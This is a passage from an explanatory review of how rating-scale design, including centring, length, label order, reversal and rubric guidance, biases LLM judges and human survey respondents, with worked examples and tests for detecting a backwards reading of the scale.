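| Moderately toxic | 5 | 0.5 (middle) | +2.5 | 0.75 (high) |
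| Extremely toxic | 10 | 1 (high) | +5 | 1 (high) |

If a comment's toxicity has strength t, from 0 to 1, its rescaled rating is t on the scale from 0 to 10 and ½ + t/2 on the centred scale. The top third begins at 2/3, so on the centred scale a comment enters the top category when t exceeds 1/3. Every comment that belonged in the middle category moves to the top one, and the bottom category is left empty.

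Toxicity is unipolar, meaning it runs from absent to strong. It has no opposite for the negative numbers to describe, so they have no obvious use. Sentiment and political leaning are bipolar, with opposite poles on either side of a neutral point. For a neutral review, 0 on the centred scale and 5 on the 0 to 10 scale both rescale to 0.5, so the confusion does not arise.

This explanation fits the results, but Jo and colleagues infer it from the distribution of the ratings, because the models returned scores without explaining them. Toxicity was also the only unipolar quality in the experiment, so some other difference between the tasks could contribute. The prompt does not obviously explain the results, because it told the models to give the lowest score to a text with no toxicity, and many ratings on the centred scales appear to depart from that instruction.

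The human labels put 43% of the comments in the top third, which is closer to the results from the centred scales than to those from the others. This does not show that the centred scales measure the strength of toxicity better, because each label records the share of annotators who called the comment toxic or very toxic. A comment that everyone finds slightly toxic could therefore get the highest possible label.

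### How people react to the same numbers

Survey researchers found a similar effect in people decades earlier. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports a survey in which 1,032 German adults rated how successful they had been in life. Both versions of the scale had 11 points and ran from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful", but one was numbered from 0 to 10 and the other from −5 to +5. On the 0 to 10 scale, 34% of people chose a number from 0 to 5, while only 13% chose the equivalent numbers, −5 to 0, on the other scale. The average rating was 6.4 on the 0 to 10 scale and 7.3 on the −5 to +5 scale after converting its ratings to 0 to 10.

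Schwarz and colleagues tested whether people avoided negative scores because they were embarrassed to give them to themselves. They had 101 students rate either their own success or their parents'. The centred scale raised the average from 5.96 to 7.38 for the students' own success and from 7.04 to 8.13 for their parents'. Embarrassment should have made the effect clearly larger for the students themselves, but they found no reliable difference.

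In a further experiment, 22 students read another person's rating of satisfaction with their own health and guessed how often that person had seen a doctor in the past month. The rating was one step above the bottom of the scale. The students guessed an average of 1.0 visits when it appeared as 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 2.2 when it appeared as −4 on a scale from −5 to +5. The numbers changed how the students interpreted the rating. Schwarz and colleagues conclude that people read 0 as the absence of a quality and negative numbers as the presence of its opposite. "Not at all successful" therefore suggests failure when it labels the bottom of the −5 to +5 scale.

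Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad (2007), in *Color, Labels, and Interpretive Heuristics for Response Scales*, found a shift in the same direction when they replaced the numbers 1 to 7 with −3 to +3. Colour also affected the answers. The low end of a scale seemed more extreme to respondents when the two ends had different hues than when they were shades of one hue.

Verbal labels can limit these effects. Toepoel and Dillman (2011), in *Words, numbers, and visual heuristics in web surveys*, numbered a five-point scale from 2 to −2 and coloured its ends. The changes affected answers only when the points between the ends had no verbal labels. This may help explain why centring changed fewer categories on the models' whole-number scales. The prompts for those scales also labelled intermediate levels, such as "slightly toxic", whereas the prompts for continuous scales defined only the two ends and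 the middle. However, the two formats also differ in whether they allow decimals, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels.

People sometimes give lower ratings on scales centred on zero. Bottoni and Aizpurua analysed interviews with 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain, who rated the effects of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". The average rating for its effect on people in the world was 3.19 on the scale from 0 to 10 and 2.56 on the scale from −5 to +5, after converting the second scale to 0 to 10. About 71% of people chose a number below the midpoint on the first scale, compared with 82% on the second. Ratings were slightly lower on the centred scale for all five questions.

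Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that negative numbers helped people express how serious they considered the problem, which is compatible with Schwarz and colleagues' account. If a minus sign means "bad", people who do not see themselves as failures will avoid negative numbers, and people who expect climate change to do harm will choose them. A researcher therefore cannot correct for a centred scale by subtracting a fixed amount, because the size and direction of the shift depend on the question.

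### Which scale agrees best with people?

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the scale on which models agree most closely with people. Twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, covered sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and chatbot answers. All raters could use fractions on every scale, so a wider scale did not allow finer ratings.

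The study used the intraclass correlation to measure agreement between average human ratings and average model ratings. This is 1 when the two sets are identical, and it falls when one set is consistently higher, even if both put the items in the same order. Agreement was 0.853 on the scale from 0 to 5, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10. The average gap between people and models was 11.1%, 11.5% and 12.2% of the scale respectively, so the choice of scale made little practical difference.

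The students may have contributed more than the models to the poor result for 0 to 10. Both groups switched scales, so either could have caused the drop, but the models agreed with one another slightly better on 0 to 10 than on the other scales. Among the six men, agreement fell from 0.904 on 0 to 5 to 0.836 on 0 to 10, while among the six women it hardly changed. Agreement with the models fell by 0.088 for the men and 0.026 for the women. We can learn little about gender from six people in each group, but these results show that a few raters can strongly influence which scale performs best.

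The best scale also varied between benchmarks. For sentence similarity, agreement with people was highest on 0 to 100, at 0.928. For the chatbot answers of MT-Bench, it was highest on 0 to 10, at 0.570, although that scale was the weakest on the other five benchmarks. Each of these figures is based on 25 items. The best scale varied between models too. Mistral 7B, for example, agreed best with people on 0 to 100. The study supports 0 to 5 as a reasonable starting point for tasks like these, but not a general rule.

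### When a longer scale helps

Search engines need ratings to put documents in order. In *Likert or Not*, Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate how relevant documents were to a query on scales with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 points. It rated the 100 best matches from a keyword search for each query in ten collections. The researchers then sorted the documents by rating and compared the order with human relevance labels. A perfect order scores 1, and the documents at the top count most towards the score.

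The average score over the ten collections was 0.527 with a two-point scale, 0.558 with three points, 0.568 with five, 0.574 with seven and 0.571 with eleven. Most of the gain came from adding a third point, and the benefit levelled off at around seven.

Ties are a likely reason for the pattern. If a model can only answer "relevant" or "not relevant", it sorts 100 documents into two groups, and its ratings can't be used to order the documents within a group. Each additional point on the scale can separate some of the tied documents, until the model stops making finer distinctions or makes them unreliably.

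Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, also breaks most ties. Godfrey and colleagues suggest this may explain why an earlier study that used such averages found no advantage in long scales. In that study, document rankings were worse with scales of ten or more labels than with a two-point scale.

The Touche collection was an exception: its score fell from 0.427 on a two-point scale to 0.359 on an eleven-point one. Touche tests searches for arguments, but the prompt asked only about general relevance, and Godfrey and colleagues suspect that this mismatch caused the drop. If the prompt asks about the wrong quality, a longer scale only measures that quality in more detail.

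### The names and order of the scores

A prompt can present the same five score descriptions in a different order or with different labels. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) started with a rubric that described the scores from 1 to 5. It then listed the descriptions from 5 to 1, shuffled them, or replaced the numbers with letters from E to A or Roman numerals from i to v. The table gives the share of ratings that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 model responses with human scores.

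| Judge | Descending order | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |

Most changes were small. When GPT-4o saw the descriptions in descending order, the ratings that changed shifted by an average of 1.2 points. The judges ran at temperature zero, but Godfrey and colleagues note that a model's answers can vary a little even then. The table compares one run of each prompt with one run of the original, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

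A rating can change without getting worse. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.567 with the original rubric, 0.584 with descending order and 0.575 with Roman numerals. For Qwen3-8B, descending order raised the correlation from 0.509 to 0.522, but Roman numerals lowered it to 0.481. Letters slightly raised the correlation for DeepSeek-V3 and slightly lowered it for GPT-4o. Many ratings changed, but the correlations changed little because many of the changes cancel out.

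Li, Dou and colleagues recommend trying descending order or unusual labels and avoiding random order. In their own results, however, random order gave GPT-4o its highest correlation on BiGGen Bench, at 0.595, so the advice is hard to treat as a rule. Evaluators would have to test the options on the judge they plan to use, comparing its scores with human ratings of similar texts.

### Why the best scale depends on the task

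These studies reach different answers partly because they measure success differently. Suppose people rate three documents 2, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 3, 4 and 5. A search engine using the judge's ratings would put the documents in the right order. A safety team that blocks every document rated 4 or higher would block two using the judge's ratings but only one using people's. Godfrey and colleagues measured only the order, where extra points on the scale help to break ties. Li, Zhao and colleagues also penalised ratings that were consistently too high or too low, which extra points do not correct.

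The precision of the human labels also matters, because a short scale suits a label with three values but loses detail when the label is finer. For political leaning, Jo and colleagues compared the models' ratings with human labels that had only three categories: left, centre and right. Average agreement, on a measure that equals 1 when every text is put in the right category, was 0.58 on three-point whole-number scales and 0.48 on 21-point ones. For sentiment, the human label was an average of 20 people's ratings and could take many values. Three-point whole-number scales had the lowest correlations with these labels, between 0.87 and 0.90, while the best scales reached 0.95.

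Scale choice also matters more when the criterion is vague. Li, Zhao and colleagues checked how well each model agreed with itself across the three scales. The average intraclass correlation was 0.958 for moral choices but 0.740 for the open-ended chatbot answers of MT-Bench. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so some of this inconsistency would have appeared even on a single scale. Even so, scores from different scales are less comparable for chatbot answers than for moral choices.

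Research on people and research on language models support similar advice about which numbers to use. Schwarz and colleagues recommend scales that start at zero for measuring the strength of a single quality, and scales that run from negative to positive for choosing between opposites. Jo and colleagues recommend that toxicity scales avoid negative numbers and use the lowest number for "not toxic". That way, if a model answers 0 on a scale from 0 to 10 because it found nothing toxic, its answer is correctly recorded as "not toxic".

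## When a model misreads the scale's direction

If a model acting as a judge rates an excellent summary 1 out of 5, it may have found the summary poor or taken 1 to be the best possible score. The researcher can't tell which from the score alone. Ratings can also be misleading because a model favours certain numbers whatever they mean, agrees with every statement, or keeps to the middle of the scale. These faults can look alike in the data, but they distort results in different ways.

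### The four faults on the same items

Suppose a researcher asks a model how organised it is by having it rate four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). "I keep my files in order" and "I finish tasks on time" are ordinary items. The other two, "I leave a mess behind me" and "I put things off", are reverse-keyed, so the researcher replaces each of their ratings x with 8 − x before averaging all four.

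The table shows invented ratings for a model that reads the scale correctly and for models with each of the four faults. The last column gives the ratings of the same four items after the researcher swaps the labels, so that 1 means "strongly agree" and 7 means "strongly disagree".

| Behaviour | Ordinary items | Reverse-keyed items | Score | Ratings after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the scale correctly | 6, 7 | 2, 1 | 6.5 | 2, 1, 6, 7 |
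| Always takes 1 to mean "strongly agree" | 2, 1 | 6, 7 | 1.5 | 2, 1, 6, 7 |
| Favours the number 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 4 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| Agrees with everything | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Stays near the middle | 5, 5 | 3, 3 | 5 | 3, 3, 5, 5 |

The model that reads the scale backwards gets the same score as a very disorganised model, and its answers are consistent with each other. The model that favours 6 and the model that agrees with everything give contradictory answers, since their ratings indicate that they both finish tasks on time and put things off. These two models give identical ratings until the researcher swaps the scale's labels. The model that stays near the middle could simply be moderately organised.

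If the questionnaire had only the two ordinary items, the model that favours 6 and the model that agrees with everything would both score 6, almost the same as the model that reads the scale correctly.

### What reverse-keyed items can separate

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe each rating with the formula

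x = m + k(θ − m) + b + e.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the model's level of the trait, and k is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. The term b is a push towards one end of the scale that doesn't depend on the item, and e is random error. If F is the average rating of the ordinary items and R is the average rating of the reverse-keyed ones, before any rescoring, the estimates are

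θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m.

For both the model that agrees with everything and the model that favours 6, F and R are 6, so θ is 4 and b is +2. For the model that reads the scale backwards, F is 1.5 and R is 6.5, so θ is 1.5 and b is 0. Reverse-keyed items can therefore reveal a constant bias towards one end of the scale, but they can't distinguish a backwards reading from a genuinely low level of the trait.

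Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. People who rated a trait's ordinary items high tended to rate its reverse-keyed items low, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits. Among models, the correlations were positive, from +0.61 to +0.81. Under the formula, the covariance of F and R equals the variance of b minus the variance of θ, so a positive correlation means that the models differ more in their push towards one end of the scale (b) than in the trait (θ).

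This push accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. The correlations stayed positive after excluding the five models that gave the same number for all 300 items. The push was somewhat weaker in the ten proprietary models than in the 46 open ones.

These shares describe differences between models, not how much of each rating is wrong. If developers train their models towards a similar character, the trait will hardly vary between them, and even a modest bias in the ratings can account for most of the differences.

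The push also went in different directions in different models, so a general tendency to agree cannot explain it. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested for this tendency in five models' answers to questions about legal texts. A neutral prompt asked the model to choose between two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, all five models rejected the first option more often when asked whether it was right or whether they agreed with it than when given the neutral prompt. In German and Polish there was no clear pattern.

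Braun concludes that models favour the word "no" in English, whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The counts for the "disagree" question suggest a different explanation. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times under the neutral prompt, so if its answers had been consistent, it would have replied "no" to "Do you disagree?" 2,129 times, but it did so only 1,476 times. The other four models also said "no" less often than consistency required. This is not visible in Braun's percentages because they compare the "no" replies with the number of times each model had chosen the second option, although "no" now stood for the first.

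The English results fit better with a tendency to reject whichever option the question proposes. They would also fit a bias towards the option listed first in the neutral prompt. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no", so researchers need to measure the direction for each model.

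### Preferences for particular numbers

In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) asked five open models for random whole numbers within a rating scale's range to see which numbers each model favoured. A model with no preference would give every number the same probability. Llama and Prometheus leaned towards the highest numbers, Gemma towards both ends of the range, and Qwen and Mistral towards 1.

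Qwen's and Mistral's preferred numbers changed when the range was 1 to 5, and putting the instructions for a rating task before the request changed the models' preferences considerably. A researcher therefore can't look up a model's preferred number once and correct for it everywhere.

Asato and colleagues used the measured preferences to adjust the models' ratings. On a scale from 0 to 5, each of the six numbers should have a probability of 1/6. If a model picks 5 half the time and each other number a tenth of the time, the full correction divides the weight of 5 by three and multiplies the other weights by five thirds. The software then converts the weights back into probabilities. They chose the strength of the correction by trying several values on items with human scores.

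With the task's instructions included, the correction raised the average rank correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity from 0.619 to 0.715. Most of the gain came from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.075 to 0.470. The average for the other four models rose only from 0.755 to 0.776.

For the helpfulness of chatbot responses, the correlation barely changed, from 0.130 to 0.138. Four of the five models gave most responses a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, but they had not favoured 3 when picking random numbers, so the correction made 3 even more likely. A model may overuse different numbers when rating than when picking at random.

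Instruction tuning seems to strengthen these preferences. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) had base and tuned versions of four models rate translations from 0 to 9. The tuned models' scores often clustered around 8, while the base models' scores were spread out. The clustering looked similar for several language pairs whose human scores were distributed differently, so translation quality can't fully explain it.

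Tuning still usually made the models better judges. It strengthened the correlation between their scores and human scores in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and language pair, and all four exceptions involved Gemma. For English to German, tuning lowered Gemma's correlation from 0.33 to 0.08, as its scores became extremely concentrated. A judge can overuse one number and still be useful if its other scores follow translation quality, but it can't distinguish good translations from bad ones if it gives almost all of them an 8.

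### Retreating to the middle

A model that avoids the ends of the scale makes different items look more alike than they are. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) compared models' ratings of videos with people's. Qwen's ratings clustered near the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.82, compared with 1.43 for people. Gemini gave lower ratings than people did, averaging 2.66 compared with 3.51, but its ordering was closer to people's than Qwen's was, with a correlation of 0.38 compared with 0.24.

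A researcher could raise all of Gemini's ratings by the same amount to match the human average. Stretching Qwen's ratings would restore their spread, but videos with the same rating would still be tied. Giving the models examples or asking them to reason step by step reduced the clustering without removing it, and step-by-step reasoning lowered both models' averages further.

Always giving middling answers can also make a model seem to share the values of people with moderate answers, although it has taken no position. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model that always answers 0.5 is only 0.1 away from someone who answers 0.6 but 0.4 away from someone who answers 0.9. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) therefore includes an imaginary respondent that always picks the midpoint, as a baseline for real models. The paper's results suggest that Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large tend to favour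 middle answers.

The consequences depend on how the scores are used. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), which examines models that score clinical tests, treats this tendency as a patient safety issue. A patient with severe symptoms who gets a middling score could wait too long for treatment.

### Seven judges with the scale reversed

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether judges follow a scale's stated definitions or the usual meaning of its numbers. Seven judges rated material from five benchmarks at temperature zero. In the ordinary run, 5 meant excellent and 1 meant very poor. The reversed run kept the same criteria but flipped the whole scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. Another run repeated the ordinary prompt.

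To compare the runs, the researchers convert each reversed score s to 6 − s. A summary that gets a 2 on the reversed scale therefore counts as a 4. On the ten-point scale of the benchmark MT-Bench, the conversion is 11 − s. They then calculate

difference = repeat agreement − reversal agreement,

which removes the disagreement that occurs even when the prompt stays the same, much as *JudgeSense* does for rewording. The table shows six of the judges on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. The seventh, Qwen3.5-122B, had a difference of 0.049. Some differences are off by 0.001 because of rounding.

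| Judge | Repeat agreement | Reversal agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.077 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.796 | 0.755 | 0.042 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.027 |

Reversing the scale adds far more disagreement to Gemma-4-31B's ratings than to GPT-5.4's. Reversal agreement alone doesn't show this difference, because it is 0.808 for Gemma and 0.819 for GPT-5.4. Gemma almost always repeats its score when nothing changes, with an agreement of 0.977, so the reversal adds 0.977 − 0.808 = 0.169, or about 17 disagreements per 100 ratings. GPT-5.4 gives a different score on 14 of 100 ratings even when nothing changes, and the reversal adds only about 4.

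The difference exceeded 0.02 for 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and for 25 of these the confidence interval also excluded zero. The largest difference was 0.333, for Gemma on MT-Bench. MT-Bench uses a ten-point scale, which makes exact agreement harder to achieve, so this difference isn't directly comparable with those on five-point scales. The larger Qwen model had a larger difference than the smaller one on four of the five benchmarks.

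The effect also varied between criteria. On SummEval, six of the seven judges were least affected when rating consistency (whether the summary matches its source) and most affected when rating coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge depends less on the numbers when it can check a text against something. They note exceptions such as safety, which was among the most affected qualities on another benchmark despite having fairly explicit criteria.

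These results show that the judges mostly followed the reversed scale but departed from it on some items. The order of the summarisation systems was similar on both scales, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. If a judge had ignored the new labels and kept giving the same numbers, the conversion would have turned each 5 into a 1 and each 4 into a 2, so only the 3s would have agreed and the order of the systems would have reversed.

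Two kinds of fault don't show up in the difference. A judge that gives every summary a 3 gets a perfect result, because 6 − 3 = 3. So does a judge that misreads the direction every time. If it gives an excellent summary a 1 on the ordinary scale and a 5 on the reversed scale, the conversion turns the 5 into a 1, and the two wrong ratings agree.

### Does averaging both directions help?

Kim and colleagues also averaged each ordinary score with the converted score from the reversed run. The average agreed with human ratings better than the ordinary score alone in 13 of 14 comparisons, raising rank correlation by 0.003 to 0.040. On the three benchmarks for identifying the better response, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases, by up to 3.3 percentage points. It stayed the same in two cases and fell in two.

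However, averaging any two ratings can be better than using one, because it can cancel some random error and the half-points can break ties. The researchers therefore compared mixed pairs with pairs of ordinary ratings and pairs of reversed ratings, using four open judges on the five benchmarks. The mixed pair did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of the 20 combinations of judge and benchmark.

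On RewardBench, a benchmark of helpful and safe responses, Gemma was 2.84 percentage points more accurate with one ordinary and one reversed rating than with two ordinary ratings, but only 0.19 points more accurate than with two reversed ratings. Two reversed ratings were therefore about 2.65 points more accurate than two ordinary ones, so most of the gain came from reversing the scale rather than from combining the two directions. This is also evidence against the objection that reversing the scale merely confuses the judge.

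Whether averaging removes a fault depends on how the fault affects the ratings when the labels are swapped. In the invented questionnaire, the model that favours 6 gives "I keep my files in order" a 6 both times. The second rating converts to 8 − 6 = 2, so the average is 4. This cancels the model's preference for 6, but the average doesn't show how organised the model is. The model that agrees with everything gives a 6 and then a 2. The 2 converts to 6, so the average is also 6 and still reflects the model's tendency to agree.

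Averaging can also hide a backwards reading. If a judge always treats high numbers as good, it gives an excellent summary a 5 on both the normal and reversed scales. The reversed score converts to 1, so the average is 3. The summary then looks mediocre, and the judge appears to avoid extreme scores. Researchers should therefore compare the two ratings before averaging them.

The average across the two scale directions is correct only if their errors are equal and opposite. For this reason, *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), which tests models on a questionnaire about moral values, gives its main results for the ordinary scale and reports the average only as a secondary estimate.

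### Separating the numbers from their order

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) keeps the numbers in place and reverses their labels. This gives "Strongly agree" a different number and also moves it to the other end of the list. A model that favours the last option will seem to favour high numbers.

The direction of the answer scale may matter a great deal for small models. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), flipping the scale changed the average answers of a model based on Phi-3-mini by about 0.20 on a range from 0 to 1. The original order produced higher values in every group tested, which the paper interprets as a preference for options that come later in the list. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) also found that models' answers to questions about cultural values changed depending on whether the options were in ascending or descending order.

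A researcher can separate the two influences by also listing the scale from 7 down to 1 without changing what any number means, as Li, Dou and colleagues did with a five-point rubric. If the ratings change, the order caused the change.

### How instruction tuning affects the faults

Early research suggested that reversing a scale seldom mattered. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a 44-item personality questionnaire in 2,500 versions, combining five instructions, five phrasings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of answer label and two scale directions. The scale was either ascending, where 1 meant strong disagreement, or descending, where 1 meant strong agreement.

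Most of the results were close together, and Huang and colleagues concluded that the model was satisfactorily reliable. But 77 of the 2,500 versions, or 3.08%, produced a very different personality, which an average over all versions would have hidden. The researchers linked nearly all of these to descending scales, labels such as 1 and 2, and prompts in Arabic or Chinese. Only 50 versions combined all these features, so at least 27 of the unusual results lacked at least one of them. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5 had trouble connecting the numbers with their descriptions in these languages.

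Base models have much more trouble with the direction of a scale than instruction-tuned models do. *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?* (Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models from four families, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. It used 1,235 opinion questions, each with five rewordings of the answer scale, six orders of the options and four kinds of label. Base models favoured early options, reacted to the labels and often failed to answer in the required format. Some gave opposite answers to the same question when the scale was presented differently.

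Instruction tuning reduced response variance by about half. Kandlinger and colleagues conclude that it enables models to treat equivalent scales as equivalent. That conclusion seems to conflict with the experiment on reversed scales, in which all seven judges were instruction-tuned and each exceeded the 0.02 margin on at least two benchmarks.

The findings are compatible because the studies use different standards. Kandlinger and colleagues compare tuned models with base models, which are easy to improve on, and half of a large variance is still substantial. Kim and colleagues compare each judge with its own repeated ratings, so even a few extra disagreements per 100 count against it. Tuning makes a model much more likely to follow the labels, but the numbers attached to them still influence some ratings.

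Tuning may also replace one fault with another. In the translation experiment by Sato and colleagues, tuning concentrated the scores on a few numbers. If scores vary less after tuning, researchers should therefore check whether the model reads the scale better or just uses fewer numbers.

When the options were in random order, tuned models were more consistent without labels such as A, B and C. Labels add a step where the model can make a mistake, because after choosing an answer it has to find the label that stands for it in that version of the prompt. Without labels, it can repeat the words of the answer.

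### Why internal consistency misses a backwards reading

Researchers often assess a questionnaire by its internal consistency, which measures how closely the answers to its items go together. The most common statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For a questionnaire with n items, it is

α = n/(n − 1) · (1 − Σ Var(xᵢ)/Var(T)),

where xᵢ is the rating of item i after reverse-keying and T is the total of the ratings. The variances are calculated across respondents, which here are models or repeated runs.

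Suppose every respondent reads a seven-point scale backwards, so that each x becomes 8 − x. The average changes from x̄ to 8 − x̄. The distance of each rating from the average becomes

(8 − x) − (8 − x̄) = −(x − x̄).

Reversing the scale changes only the sign of each rating's distance from the item's mean, and squaring removes the sign, so each item's variance stays the same. The total across n items changes from T to 8n − T, which has the same variance. Cronbach's alpha is therefore exactly the same, even though every answer now has the opposite meaning. In the invented questionnaire, the correct ratings after reverse-keying are 6, 7, 6 and 7, and the backwards ones are 2, 1, 2 and 1, which are equally spread out.

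Repeat agreement has the same weakness, since a model that reads the scale backwards every time will repeat its wrong answers perfectly.

If only some models read the scale backwards, internal consistency can increase. Ten well-organised models will differ only slightly in their scores, and mostly by chance, so the correlations between items may be low. If three of them read the scale backwards, those three will score low on every item and the other seven will score high, and this error will make the items correlate strongly.

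Meyer and colleagues point out that consistently favouring one end of the scale can also make items appear to measure the same thing, especially when a questionnaire has few reverse-keyed items. A high alpha therefore shows that the answers follow a pattern, but not what causes it.

### Tests that reveal a backwards reading

The most direct test is to include items whose correct rating is beyond doubt. A model judging accuracy could rate the answers "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5". For an agreement scale, the items could be "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Spain". A model that reads the scale backwards will swap the two ratings. One that agrees with everything or favours high numbers will rate both items highly, and one that favours the middle of the scale will rate both too close to 4.

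These items need to appear in every version of the prompt, because a model may understand one version and misread another. A few items are enough to reveal a model that always reads the scale backwards, but finding occasional errors takes more. If a model misreads the scale on a random share f of items, the chance of catching at least one error with n test items is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At an error rate of 3%, that chance is 46% with 20 items and 95% with 100.

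Easy items are not a sufficient test, because a judge may rate an obviously wrong answer correctly and still lose track of the scale's direction when it rates a long, ambiguous one. The difference between consistency and coherence on SummEval makes this plausible, so a researcher should also rerun some of the real items with the labels reversed.

Repeating the ratings with the scale reversed separates a preference for particular numbers from a tendency to agree, as the invented questionnaire shows. It also identifies a model that always gives 1 the same meaning, but it can't identify one that misreads the direction both times, so the researcher also needs the items with known ratings.

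Researchers can also check a score against the model's explanation. The judges in the reversal experiment had to write their reasoning before giving a score. If a judge writes that a summary is well organised and has no flaws, then gives it a 1 on a scale where 5 is excellent, it has probably reversed the scale. A person or another program can classify each explanation as favourable, mixed or unfavourable without seeing the score, and the researcher can then look for explanations that conflict with their scores.

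A conflict between the explanation and the number is strong evidence of an error, but agreement is weaker evidence that the number is right. A model can write an explanation that fits its number without having used that reasoning to choose the number. The comparison is also less useful for middling ratings. An explanation that lists some strengths and some weaknesses could accompany a 3 or a 4, so it won't reveal whether the model chose 4 by default.

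## What explicit guidance about the scale does and does not fix

An evaluator who suspects that a model is misusing a scale will usually try to explain the scale better, with anything from a few words about which end is which to a page of definitions and examples. The explanation helps only if it addresses the model's actual fault. For instance, a longer description of toxicity won't correct a model that recognises a harmless comment but rates it 0 on a scale from −5 to +5.

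### From a bare prompt to a guided one

A bare prompt gives only the quality and the range:

> Rate the toxicity of this comment from 1 to 5. Comment: …

The version below adds, in order, the direction of the scale, an explained label for every point, rated examples, a short rubric and a request for reasons before the score.

> Rate how toxic this comment is from 1 to 5. Higher numbers mean more toxic.
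>
> - 1 = not toxic: no insult, contempt or threat
> - 2 = slightly toxic: dismissive, but no direct insult
> - 3 = moderately toxic: one mild insult
> - 4 = strongly toxic: a harsh insult, or several mild ones
> - 5 = extremely toxic: a threat, or abuse aimed at a group
>
> Examples: "Thanks for the link" = 1. "Only a fool would believe this" = 3. "Someone should beat you up" = 5.
>
> Consider only how the comment treats people. Ignore swearing that is aimed at nobody, and ignore whether the opinion is right.
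>
> First name the words that decide the rating. Then finish with "Score:" and the number. Comment: …

| Addition | Fault it targets |
|---|---|
| Direction | The model takes 1 to mean the most toxic |
| Explained labels | The model has to guess what 2, 3 and 4 mean |
| Rated examples | The model is consistently too harsh or too mild, or uses only part of the scale |
| Rubric | The model rates something else, such as swearing |
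| Reasons first | The model picks a number without weighing the text |

Adding guidance about the scale doesn't directly address a model's preference for a particular number, but labels and examples may weaken that preference by giving the model a reason to choose other numbers.

It is hard to label every point on a scale without overlap. *CARE* (2026), which presents a method for combining the scores of several judges, uses a toxicity prompt that describes each score from 0 to 9. A score of 3 covers "mild insults", 5 covers "sustained insults" and 6 covers "direct insults or slurs". A comment with one mild, direct insult fits both 3 and 6, so two careful raters could follow the prompt and still disagree by three points.

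### Defining the quality and defining the numbers

Two experiments seem to give conflicting evidence about whether guidance works. Jo and colleagues found that adding a rubric to their prompts changed scale sensitivity by no more than 0.007 for any feature of the scale they varied. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared prompts with three levels of detail, measuring agreement with human ratings by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For toxicity, alpha rose from 0.910 with the shortest prompt to 0.916 with the middle one and 0.941 with the longest. For sentiment, it was 0.963 or 0.964 with all three prompts.

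One of the two studies measured how stable the ratings were, and the other measured how well they agreed with people's ratings. Stable ratings can still disagree with people's. The studies also added different guidance to their prompts, either a rubric that defines the quality being rated or explained anchors that define what the numbers mean.

In the experiment by Jo and colleagues, even the prompt without a rubric stated the direction of the scale, labelled the points of whole-number scales and asked the model to use the full range. The rubric described what to look for by splitting toxicity into parts such as insults and threats, but it added nothing about how to turn a judgement into a number. The model also had to rate each part on the same scale before giving its final score, so a model that treated 0 as "none" on a centred scale could make the same mistake for every part.

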